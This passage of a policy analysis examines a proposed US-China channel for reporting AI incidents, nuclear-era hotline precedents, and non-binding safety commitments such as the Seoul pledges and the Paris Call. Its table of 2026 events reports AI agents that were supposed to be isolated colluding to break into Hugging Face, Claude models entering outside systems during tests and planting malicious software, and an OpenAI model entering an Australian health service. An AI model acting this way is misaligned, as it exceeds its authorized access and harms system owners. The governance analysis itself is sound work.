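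According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), a week later the governments had still not explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. Trump and Bessent did not settle any of these questions in their remarks about the Shenzhen meeting.

### A definition of a notifiable incident

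*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

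Their definition covers cause and severity, but not whether the event affects the other country or how soon a warning is due. A fuller version might read:

- **Cause:** a covered model malfunctioned, acted outside its instructions, or helped a thief or other criminal, and this directly caused the event.
- **Severity:** the event killed people or could have done so, disrupted an essential service such as electricity, or involved a model entering a computer system without the owner's permission.
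- **Cross-border effect:** the event has reached people or computers in the other country, could reach them within a week, or might look to the other government like an attack.
- **Time limit:** the government sends a first notice within 24 hours of learning about the event, and a fuller one within seven days.

An event would have to meet the first three conditions, and the fourth would then set the deadline. The numbers are only illustrations, but it matters a lot when the clock starts. New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report. Even if the state told Washington at once, Beijing might hear nothing for four days, because Washington could take its full 24 hours. California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger would cut this to two days. Either delay is too long if the model is still inside a Chinese network, so developers would need to report events in progress directly to a federal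 office within a few hours.

### Five events of 2026

The table applies this definition to five events, asking in each case whether the United States would have owed China a notice.

| Event | Cause | Severity | Effect on China | Notice due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Met | Met | Possible | Probably |
| Claude models entered outside systems during tests | Met | Met | Possible in at least one case | Yes in that case |
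| An OpenAI model entered an Australian health-statistics service | Met | Met | None known | No |
| Technology outages in November | Not shown | Met | None known | No |
| A false AI-written report about a Chinese ship | Met | Met | Narrowly avoided | On paper, yes |

The Hugging Face break-in is a fairly clear case of lost control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another during OpenAI's evaluation, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The effect on China is harder to judge. Hugging Face is an American company, but Chinese developers publish models there and people worldwide download them, so an intruder able to change those files could have done harm in many countries. Under the definition above, Washington should have sent a notice before it knew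 how far the damage went, but Bessent's September wording would have allowed officials to decide that a break-in at a private company did not threaten national security.

Anthropic disclosed four intrusions by Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour reckless and found no attempt to conceal it. In one case, a model put malicious software in a public repository. Programmers in any country could have downloaded it, which is enough to meet the cross-border condition. Whether the other three cases meet it depends on where the affected systems were.

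In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records. The incident became public in September. A warning about it would not have gone through a US-China channel, but if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, three months of silence would have looked very bad.

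Counting only these, American developers disclosed six break-ins between July and September, or about two a month. At that rate, officials would use a channel often enough to stay practiced and still have time to read every message properly. But Chinese developers publish less about their models' failures, so most of the early messages would probably go from Washington to Beijing. American officials might then suspect China of holding back, or ask why they should keep reporting.

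The November outages test whether the definition avoids false alarms. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA outage to repairs of flaws that AI had found, which is an indirect connection. If the cause condition were "related to AI" instead of "directly caused", officials would have had to report the NSA outage to Beijing for no benefit.

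On the first day of an incident, a government may need to ask a question before it has anything to report. The channel should therefore let either side ask whether the other's models were involved, and require an answer within a day, even if the answer is that officials do not know yet.

The most dangerous of the five events is also the one a government would be least likely to report. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the vessel. Biddle complains that people worry about rogue AI while ignoring ordinary military use of it. Because no military would willingly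 tell a rival about such a near miss, a channel for civilian incidents should probably explicitly exclude these cases. The two armed forces could cover them in the memorandum on crisis communication that they promised in September.

### Hotlines and accident notices from the nuclear age

Governments have tried several kinds of warning system for nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and these differ mainly in whether anyone has to send a warning.

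The 1963 hotline agreement between Moscow and Washington required each government to maintain its end of a text link and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require either government to send a warning. The agreement followed the Cuban missile crisis, when Soviet diplomats in Washington still depended on a messenger to take their telegrams to the Western Union office, according to Lawfare. Leaders used the link during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were heading for the area, a movement that Soviet commanders could easily have misread.

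The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side also had to notify the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference, and to announce some missile launches in advance. The word "unexplained" would be useful in an AI agreement because it means that a government cannot wait until it understands the cause of an incident before reporting it. Neither side is known to have reported a possible detonation under the 1971 agreement, so most of its practical use has been for routine launch notices.

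The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed to set up in 1987, gave this routine work permanent offices. They are staffed around the clock and exchange short messages in fixed formats, mainly about actions that arms control agreements require each side to report. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the link to cyber incidents. In 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The message got through, but the Russian government continued to deny responsibility, which shows that a fast channel does not make the replies believable.

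The fourth model concerns civilian accidents. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published non-binding guidelines on reporting accidents that might spread radioactive material across a border. Moscow still gave no prompt warning when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Other countries first learned of a problem two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation, and Moscow announced the accident only after that. That September the IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

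The convention requires a government to notify "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, the countries that an accident has affected or may affect. The government must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then any information that would help others limit the harm. The duty applies when a release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's radiological safety. Governments may also report accidents with nuclear weapons, but do not have to. The United States and China are both parties.

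Japan informed the IAEA about the Fukushima emergency on the day it began in 2011. But in autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, probably from the southern Urals, and no government reported an accident. The amounts were too small to endanger people in Europe, so a government that wanted to stay silent could have argued that it had no duty to report. The severity condition for AI incidents would allow similar arguments. This is a reason to require warnings about any unauthorised entry by a model, instead of asking officials to judge how much harm it did.

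As the two governments have described it so far, the AI channel resembles the 1963 hotline in that neither side has to use it. Karson and Koh want to keep it voluntary, partly because a voluntary channel is easier to agree on. Washington would probably insist on this too. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

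The 1987 centres are a popular precedent, but Al-Sayed points out that a government sending an arms-control notice is reporting its own actions, whereas companies hold the facts about AI incidents. Some of the year's break-ins came to light only because the companies reported them. The 1986 convention is a closer precedent, since a government may have to report an accident at a power station that a company runs. It works for nuclear power because governments license and inspect the stations. No American agency has similar authority over frontier developers.

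### Calls that went unanswered

The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. The two countries set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link in 2008. According to Karson and Koh, calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. China left the defence link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

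On 4 February 2023, shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing again declined, and its defence ministry later said that the American use of force had not created a suitable atmosphere for a conversation.

Better equipment would not have changed this, because refusing the call was a way of showing displeasure. China had also been silent earlier, and said that the balloon was a civilian weather airship blown off course only after it had appeared over Montana. American officials did not believe this, and perhaps never would have, but the explanation would have been a little more credible if it had come sooner. If an AI agent strayed into a foreign network, its government would likewise have only a short time in which an innocent explanation would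 still be plausible.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, write notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The proposal is modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. The paper argues that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. That is partly true, but China cancelled the maritime talks after Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Regular meetings can build habits that help in a small incident, but they don't guarantee that either side will respond in a large one.

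### Why a government might stay silent

The most obvious motive for withholding a notice is to avoid blame. Sending one means admitting that a company lost control of its model, and the other government could publicise this, demand compensation or use it to argue for restrictions. The agreement could say that a notice is not an admission of responsibility, and the form could omit any question about fault. Karson and Koh propose keeping attribution out of the channel altogether and using the channel regularly outside emergencies, so that a notice would be one of several messages the two offices exchange each month and would not look like an admission of fault.

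The receiving government could also promise not to publish a notice for, say, 30 days. However, Al-Sayed worries that a channel between states can hide failures that a developer should answer for. The promise should therefore bind only the receiving government, so that the sender remains free to tell its own public.

A second motive is fear of exposing a weakness. A rival warned that a model has broken into the power grid also learns that the grid can be broken into. The sender can reduce this risk by limiting the first notice to the effects and the precautions to take, and leaving out the flaw until engineers have repaired it. This is harder if both countries use the same faulty software, because the receiver then needs to know about the flaw to protect itself. The sender could instead tell the software's maker, which can repair the flaw for everyone.

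Governments and companies also have secrets to protect. Reporting an incident may reveal that a developer has an unreleased model with a new ability, or that an intelligence agency was watching a particular network. A notice could refer to "an unreleased model" without naming it, and mark other details as withheld. Civilian offices would find this easier than military ones, since they hold fewer secrets and are less exposed to political retaliation. Even so, a government would probably be much more willing to report an embarrassing test than an incident involving its own spies.

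These measures make it easier for a government to warn the other side but add little to the risks of staying silent. The Soviet government could not hide Chernobyl for long, because radiation reached Sweden and could be traced to its source. But the traces of a break-in may not show whether an AI model was responsible, let alone whose model it was, so a government may expect never to be found out. A law requiring developers to disclose serious incidents publicly by a fixed date would give the government less reason to stay silent, because it would gain only a few weeks by doing so.

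### Answering a warning

The receiving side can also stay silent, as Beijing did in 2023. The defence link is a poor model because officials need 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, twice the time limit suggested above for a first warning. Written messages would work better than telephone calls because they would give the other side the facts even if nobody acknowledged them.

The receiving government's duties could be modest. A duty officer would acknowledge the message within an hour, without needing political approval, and pass it to whoever runs the threatened systems. Within a day, the government would report whether it had seen any effects. It would not have to accept the sender's explanation. Sun Chenghao made a related point in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), saying that such a mechanism needs an acknowledgement of shared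 vulnerabilities but not strategic trust.

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department, which already runs the American nuclear centre, provide the staff, with technical support from CAISI. China's foreign ministry would be the natural counterpart, supported by the CAC, or the CAC could lead. A diplomat runs the nuclear centre with a senior military officer as deputy, and Karson and Koh would copy this arrangement with a deputy from CAISI. CAISI's recent changes of leadership make it a less settled choice than it was when they wrote. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the Geneva meeting of 2024 as a mismatch, in which American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Both sides would still need technical people on duty, because two offices mismatched in this way could exchange a warning and fail to understand what had happened.

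The system also needs to include AI developers. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector was missing from the September proposal. Al-Sayed considers a channel pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. Karson and Koh would start before domestic reporting is ready, because building a channel takes time and a crisis could come first. Starting early seems right, since even a voluntary report could stop one dangerous misunderstanding. But until the US government can require developers to report incidents, China cannot infer from US silence that nothing has gone wrong.

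## Why governments start with non-binding commitments

Bessent followed a common pattern when he presented the incident channel as something less than a treaty. Governments facing a new technology often begin with non-binding commitments, even when they trust each other far more than the United States and China do. These commitments are quicker to make and leave governments more freedom, but they provide less assurance that the other side will still comply in three years.

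### Treaties, executive agreements and non-binding texts

In international law, a written agreement between states is a treaty if they intend it to bind them, whatever its title. In American law, the word covers only those binding agreements that need the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block a treaty when all 100 vote. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 48 votes for and 51 against.

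An executive agreement binds the United States under international law without the Senate vote that a treaty requires. The president still needs legal authority to make one, such as an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. Trump could probably use his own powers to promise that American officials will answer messages from Beijing, but he would need a statute to make OpenAI test a model.

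Non-binding commitments require neither a vote nor a statute, but the Secretary of State must report important ones to Congress every month, alongside binding agreements, and generally publish them within 120 days. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 has required this since an amendment took effect in September 2023. The duty covers any text that could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or that the leaders of the foreign affairs committees request in writing. A signed text with China on frontier AI would almost certainly qualify. It is less clear whether the September outcomes do, because the public has seen two parallel press documents rather than one signed text. The duty excludes texts that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency makes under its own authority. This exclusion could cover the military memorandum on crisis communication, and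 perhaps any exchange of hacking tests through the NSA.

Under China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, who approves a treaty depends mainly on its subject. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on political treaties, treaties about territory or extradition, and any that conflict with Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves many of the rest. The Standing Committee meets about every two months and is very unlikely to refuse something Xi has endorsed, so ratification is a serious obstacle only on the American side.

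| Form | Approval in Washington | Approval in Beijing | Duty under international law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty, in the American sense | President, with two thirds of the senators present | Standing Committee or State Council, depending on the subject | Yes |
| Executive agreement | President, with authority from a statute, a treaty or the constitution | As for a treaty | Yes |
| Non-binding commitment | President or an agency, with a report to Congress if it is important | Political approval, without the treaty procedure | No |

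Diplomats use "parties", "shall" and "enters into force" in binding texts, and "participants" and "intend" in non-binding ones. The draft testing clause given earlier uses "shall", so governments that wanted a non-binding text would have to change it to something like "each participant intends to have its developers test every covered model". They could keep the same models, tests and deadline.

### Legal force, depth and monitoring

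A non-binding agreement can still be a strong one. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2005) distinguishes an agreement's legal form from its depth and structure. Legal form is whether a breach would violate international law. Depth is how far the agreement makes a government depart from what it would have done anyway. Structure is mainly monitoring, which is how the other side finds out whether the government complied. For example, a non-binding promise to withhold any model that helps novices make a pathogen, backed by a monthly exchange of test results, would be deep and fairly well monitored, while a binding treaty to "promote safe AI" would require almost nothing of either country.

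Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, place agreements on a spectrum from soft to hard law. They consider an agreement harder the more it binds, the more precise it is, and the more it lets a third party interpret and apply it. Raustiala objects that an agreement either binds or does not. On either view, governments can write a precise safety baseline without making it binding.

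Breaking a treaty still usually damages a government's reputation more than breaking a non-binding commitment, and it entitles the injured state to respond with steps that would otherwise be unlawful. That entitlement adds little between the United States and China, since Washington already restricts chip exports to China without waiting for a breach. In the scenario that Finke analyses, neither power can switch off the other's chips, so even the parties to a binding limit comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke also shows how little a legal duty can achieve by itself, using the example of the Paris Agreement on climate change. It required new national plans by February 2025, but only 57 of its 194 parties had submitted one by September.

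There is already a binding agreement on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it that month under Biden but has not ratified it, so it is not obliged to carry out the convention. China did not sign. The convention requires each party to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to report periodically to the other parties. Its duties apply fully to public authorities, but each party may choose how to address private companies. It excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. It has no compute threshold and no test for biological or hacking ability, so a government could comply with every article while its leading developer released a model that nobody had tested for either danger.

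At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require official approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The treaty would limit AI development, which goes far beyond a baseline safety standard, but it shows that binding texts can vary widely in how much they require.

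| Agreement | Binding? | Depth for frontier models | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi nuclear statement, 2024 | No | None, and shallow even for the armed forces | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify | Shallow | Reports to the other parties |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | No | Shallow | None beyond whether the channel exists |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Very deep | Inspections and tracking of chips |

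### The argument for starting without legal force

Lipson (1991) asked why governments so often choose informal deals, in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* His answers were that they can reach them quickly, change them easily, avoid ratification and keep their promises less formal and visible. Abbott and Snidal added that soft arrangements suit governments that are unsure how a problem will develop, and that some of these arrangements become stepping stones to harder ones. Applied to frontier AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

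1. Two governments can agree a non-binding text faster than a treaty.
2. They can revise it as the technology changes.
3. Leaving costs less, so a cautious government is more willing to join.
4. No group of 34 senators can stop it.
5. Keeping small promises builds the trust that binding rules need.
6. So the two governments should start without legal force and add it later.

Non-binding commitments can be agreed quickly. Both governments listed the incident channel among their results six days after the American proposal. By contrast, the Council of Europe's negotiators began work on their convention in 2022 and adopted the text in May 2024, and it then needed five ratifications to take effect. But the September passages on the incident channel were quick partly because they didn't specify who would staff it or which incidents would count. Settling those points would have taken longer even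 in a non-binding text.

Being able to revise commitments matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. Companies use their freedom to revise their safety policies. Anthropic's, for example, went from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026, and five of its nine versions are from 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. By contrast, the Council of Europe convention can be amended only if every party accepts the change.

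A treaty can make its technical details easier to revise than its main text. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body may change definitions and thresholds unless the United States or China objects, and only changes to the main text need a formal amendment. They point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments. The need to revise thresholds is therefore as much a reason to put them in an annex as it is to avoid a binding agreement.

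A government can also leave a non-binding agreement without first negotiating the right to do so, and so can its rival. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as Finke explains, a party generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that says nothing about withdrawal, unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. Most treaties therefore include an exit clause, but a government that wants an easy exit has to negotiate for it. The Council of Europe convention lets a party leave on about three months' notice. Finke suggests four months for a limit on AI training, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and notes that this is shorter than the notice in most of the 86 agreements other researchers had examined. Scher and colleagues want twelve months, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large clusters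 of AI chips.

Avoiding ratification is the strongest reason for an American president to choose a non-binding agreement, but it is also what a Chinese president would find most awkward about one. Trump could approve a non-binding baseline quickly, and his successor could drop it just as quickly. A Senate vote is slow partly because the president has to win over people who will still be in office later. Lipson also recognised this drawback of informal agreements, noting that a formal treaty is a stronger signal of a government's intentions because it is harder to make.

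These four premises explain why a non-binding text is easier to sign, but they give no reason to expect anything better to follow. That depends on the premise about trust, which is a prediction and the least certain part of the argument. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, optimistically described a path on which national rules gradually tighten, safety institutes compare their tests, and an international agency grows out of their cooperation. He thought that existing structures would themselves create pressure to close loopholes, and that the first steps had been taken. One of those steps, an American duty to notify the government of very large training runs, rested on a Biden executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025, four months after Belfield wrote.

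### Why good compliance can mislead

Even if two governments kept a modest agreement perfectly for two years, that might not show they were ready for a more demanding one. *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that governments mostly comply with international agreements because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway. Governments have more to gain from cheating on more demanding promises, so those promises need stronger enforcement.

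A simple repeated game illustrates the reasoning. Let B be what a government gains each year from continued cooperation, and let δ be the weight it gives next year's gains relative to this year's. If one breach ends the cooperation for good, the government loses B(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), and it keeps its promise only if the gain from cheating, G, satisfies

G ≤ δB / (1 − δ)

With B worth $100 million and δ = 0.8, the right-hand side is $400 million. Breaking a duty to exchange test methods might save a government $5 million, so both sides keep it. Breaking a duty to hold back a leading model for six months might be worth $2 billion, five times what the cheat would lose. Deeper cooperation would normally raise B as well, but unless B also grew fivefold, perfect compliance with the first duty would not be evidence that either side would keep the second. The dollar figures are invented and governments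 don't calculate like this, but a negotiator would want to know the ratio of the gain from cheating to the loss.

The argument applies to treaties as well as to non-binding texts. It implies that a shallow agreement's good record is not enough reason to move to a deep one. The promises worth watching are those that require some sacrifice to keep, and AI companies have already made a few.

### The Seoul commitments after two years

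On 21 May 2024 sixteen AI companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a non-binding text announced jointly with South Korea. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. On paper this was a demanding promise, because a company that kept it might have to abandon a product its competitors were selling.

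Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the most recent full count. METR also recorded what each policy contained:

| Content | Companies, out of 20 signatories |
|---|---|
| A published safety policy | 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
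| All three of these elements | 6 |

The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause development, which probably leaves five. Another list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories with no framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and the only three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

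These counts are based on documents, and it is harder to learn what companies did. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve policies on 65 criteria and gave them low scores. They thought this might be natural in a young field, but also found the wording so vague that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answers. Eight months later the institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, gave xAI a failing grade for safety overall in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index covers much more than the framework, so the two ratings do not contradict each other, but a company's survey answers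 are weak evidence that it has implemented its framework.

An earlier set of promises fits the theory rather well. From 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined whether the companies kept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) summarises such work as finding that companies did best on measures such as watermarks that identify AI-generated content, and worst on securing model weights. Strong security is more expensive than watermarking and harder for outsiders to see. Some companies may also protect their weights without describing how, which would make their record look worse than it is.

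The record also has a more favourable side. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and sixteen months later there were twelve. The *International AI Safety Report* dates more than half of the frameworks to 2025, the year of the deadline. Legislators then drew on these frameworks. The European Union's Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it meets binding duties under the AI Act. Following it requires a framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. That September, California turned the non-binding promise made in Seoul into a legal duty by requiring published frameworks. This took sixteen months, less time than the Council of Europe took to draft its convention. New York followed in December.

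California could turn a company's promise into law because it has authority over companies that do business there. No legislature has authority over both the United States and China, so California's example doesn't show that the same would happen between Washington and Beijing. Governments do have one advantage over the Seoul companies, since each can retaliate if the other breaks its word. Anthropic said it dropped the pause because acting alone was difficult, and a promise between the two governments would address that difficulty if each could see that the other was keeping it.

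### What the Paris Call asks

The newest non-binding text is the Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron of France presented on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. Governments, researchers and developers are to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers are also to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This last commitment goes further than Chinese registration rules, which do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

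The wording on incidents is softer. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Measured against the five parts of a baseline, the Paris Call names a class of models without defining it and describes several acts, but it has no test of whether a developer performed them and no consequence if it did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the text lacks enforcement. The complaint is fair, though the text does commit its signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Its force therefore depends on what those authorities require, which in the United States is still very little.

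Informality also left some doubt about what the signatories had agreed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies on the first day and invited more to join. The Dutch list, a day later, had nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version omits it. A treaty has an official text and an office that keeps the list of parties, so such confusion seldom lasts. Washington and Beijing, which already disagree over whether their dialogue is about "AI" or "SI", would be wise to sign a single text in both languages even if it has no legal force.

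The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign in Paris, although Bessent joined the discussion by video. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, so three leading American companies have now made commitments that their government has not. No Chinese company is named among those that signed or those that stayed out.

### Exchange, stages or a fixed term

MacCarthy and Schonander want the United States and China to start with exchanges, without negotiating even a non-binding commitment. Their model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. As they describe it, the two leaders negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each government had already decided on human control for its own reasons. They think red lines and limits on release might follow once the exchanges had restored some trust. They reject the view of Chris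 McGuire, a former Biden administration official, that the talks should aim for constraints on Chinese AI and modest constraints on American AI.

Their approach works well for precautions that benefit a country even if it acts alone. An American developer that learns a better way to test for biological risk will want to use it whether or not a Chinese developer does, so there is no commitment to cheat on or verify. The approach offers much less when a precaution requires a sacrifice that is worth making only if the rival makes it too, such as delaying a profitable model for several months. Of the clauses drafted earlier, the exchange of test methods belongs to the first kind, and the duty not to publish the weights of a dangerous open model belongs mostly to the second.

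Scher and colleagues describe a longer route to their draft treaty, though they call it a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it as such:

- **Stage one:** the two leaders issue a joint declaration. They promise to avoid certain uses of AI and not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Research on verification begins.
- **Stage two:** officials set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and announce very large training runs in advance.
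- **Stage three:** the two governments negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
- **Stage four:** the binding agreement takes effect and other countries join.

Later stages concern how the world would use the time gained. Washington and Beijing have departed from this order by agreeing in principle to a channel, which belongs to stage two, without the declaration or verification research of stage one. That may not matter much, since a channel is useful by itself, and elsewhere the same authors list hotlines among the things governments could do at once. A bigger weakness is that the plan sets no dates or conditions for moving from one stage to the next, so two governments could stay in stage two for a decade and still claim to be making progress. The authors also concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

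Finke recommends a binding limit with a fixed term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke takes the idea from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research before they had agreed on any cuts. But ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI progress is fast and exponential, so Finke would have restrictions start on the first day and leave only the exit conditions for later.

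This is a good argument against a slow, non-binding start, but a less convincing one for a five-year term. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a developer at the end of the term would need only about 1/7,800 of the compute needed at the beginning to get the same result (6^5 ≈ 7,800). If gains are close to that size, governments would have to revise the compute ceiling almost every year. A duty to test is easier to combine with a fixed term, because evaluators can replace the tests without reopening the agreement.

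### The danger of a weak first step

The most serious objection to starting with non-binding commitments is that they may be worse than nothing, because they use up time and let governments and the public believe that someone has dealt with the problem. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments when they appeared but said they would later need to be backed by formal regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Two years later, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The Future of Life Institute found that five large American developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

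Governments also issue many non-binding texts because they are easy to produce. The Paris Call cites five earlier efforts, including the Seoul commitments and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The latter is apparently the appeal for stronger human oversight that leaders from more than twenty countries made on 21 September 2026. France did not sign that appeal, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, and launched its own seven weeks later. Each text takes officials' time, and a minister can point to any of them as evidence of action.

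Defenders of starting with non-binding commitments can reply that no binding agreement was available for them to displace. Trump opposes most regulation, a treaty would need 67 votes in a full Senate, and the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk between May 2024 and May 2026. The Seoul commitments don't seem to have delayed legislation in California or Brussels, and probably gave legislators a model to copy. Exchanging test methods would also be useful even if no further agreement followed.

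The evidence so far supports the argument that governments can reach soft agreements when binding ones are unavailable, but it gives less support to the claim that soft agreements provide assurance. Nobody has shown that a soft agreement prevented a binding one on frontier AI. However, an outsider who relied on the promises companies made at Seoul in 2024 would have been wrong about most of those companies. The risk is greatest when a text sets no deadline and requires no report. The US-China passages of September fit that description, except that they set a date for the next exchange.

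A non-binding text can avoid much of this. Trump and Xi could agree in Miami that within six months each government will tell the other how many covered models its developers released, how many they tested before release, and for which dangers. The text could lapse after a year unless both sides renewed it, and its last article could commit them to decide by then whether to make the testing duty binding. Missing reports would be visible within months, and the side that had kept its word would have lost little. One drawback, which Finke points out for development limits, is that expiry gives everyone with a stake in the outcome a date to organise around. Developers would know when to lobby against renewal, and so would people who wanted stricter rules.

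## What earlier agreements between rivals show

Rival governments have made similar promises about nuclear tests, warships, biological weapons, nuclear exports and commercial hacking. Whether a promise was legally binding is a poor guide to whether governments kept it. The table outlines these five cases and divides nuclear testing into an informal pause and the treaty that followed.

| Case | Promise | Binding? | How a breach could be seen | Result |
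|---|---|---|---|---|
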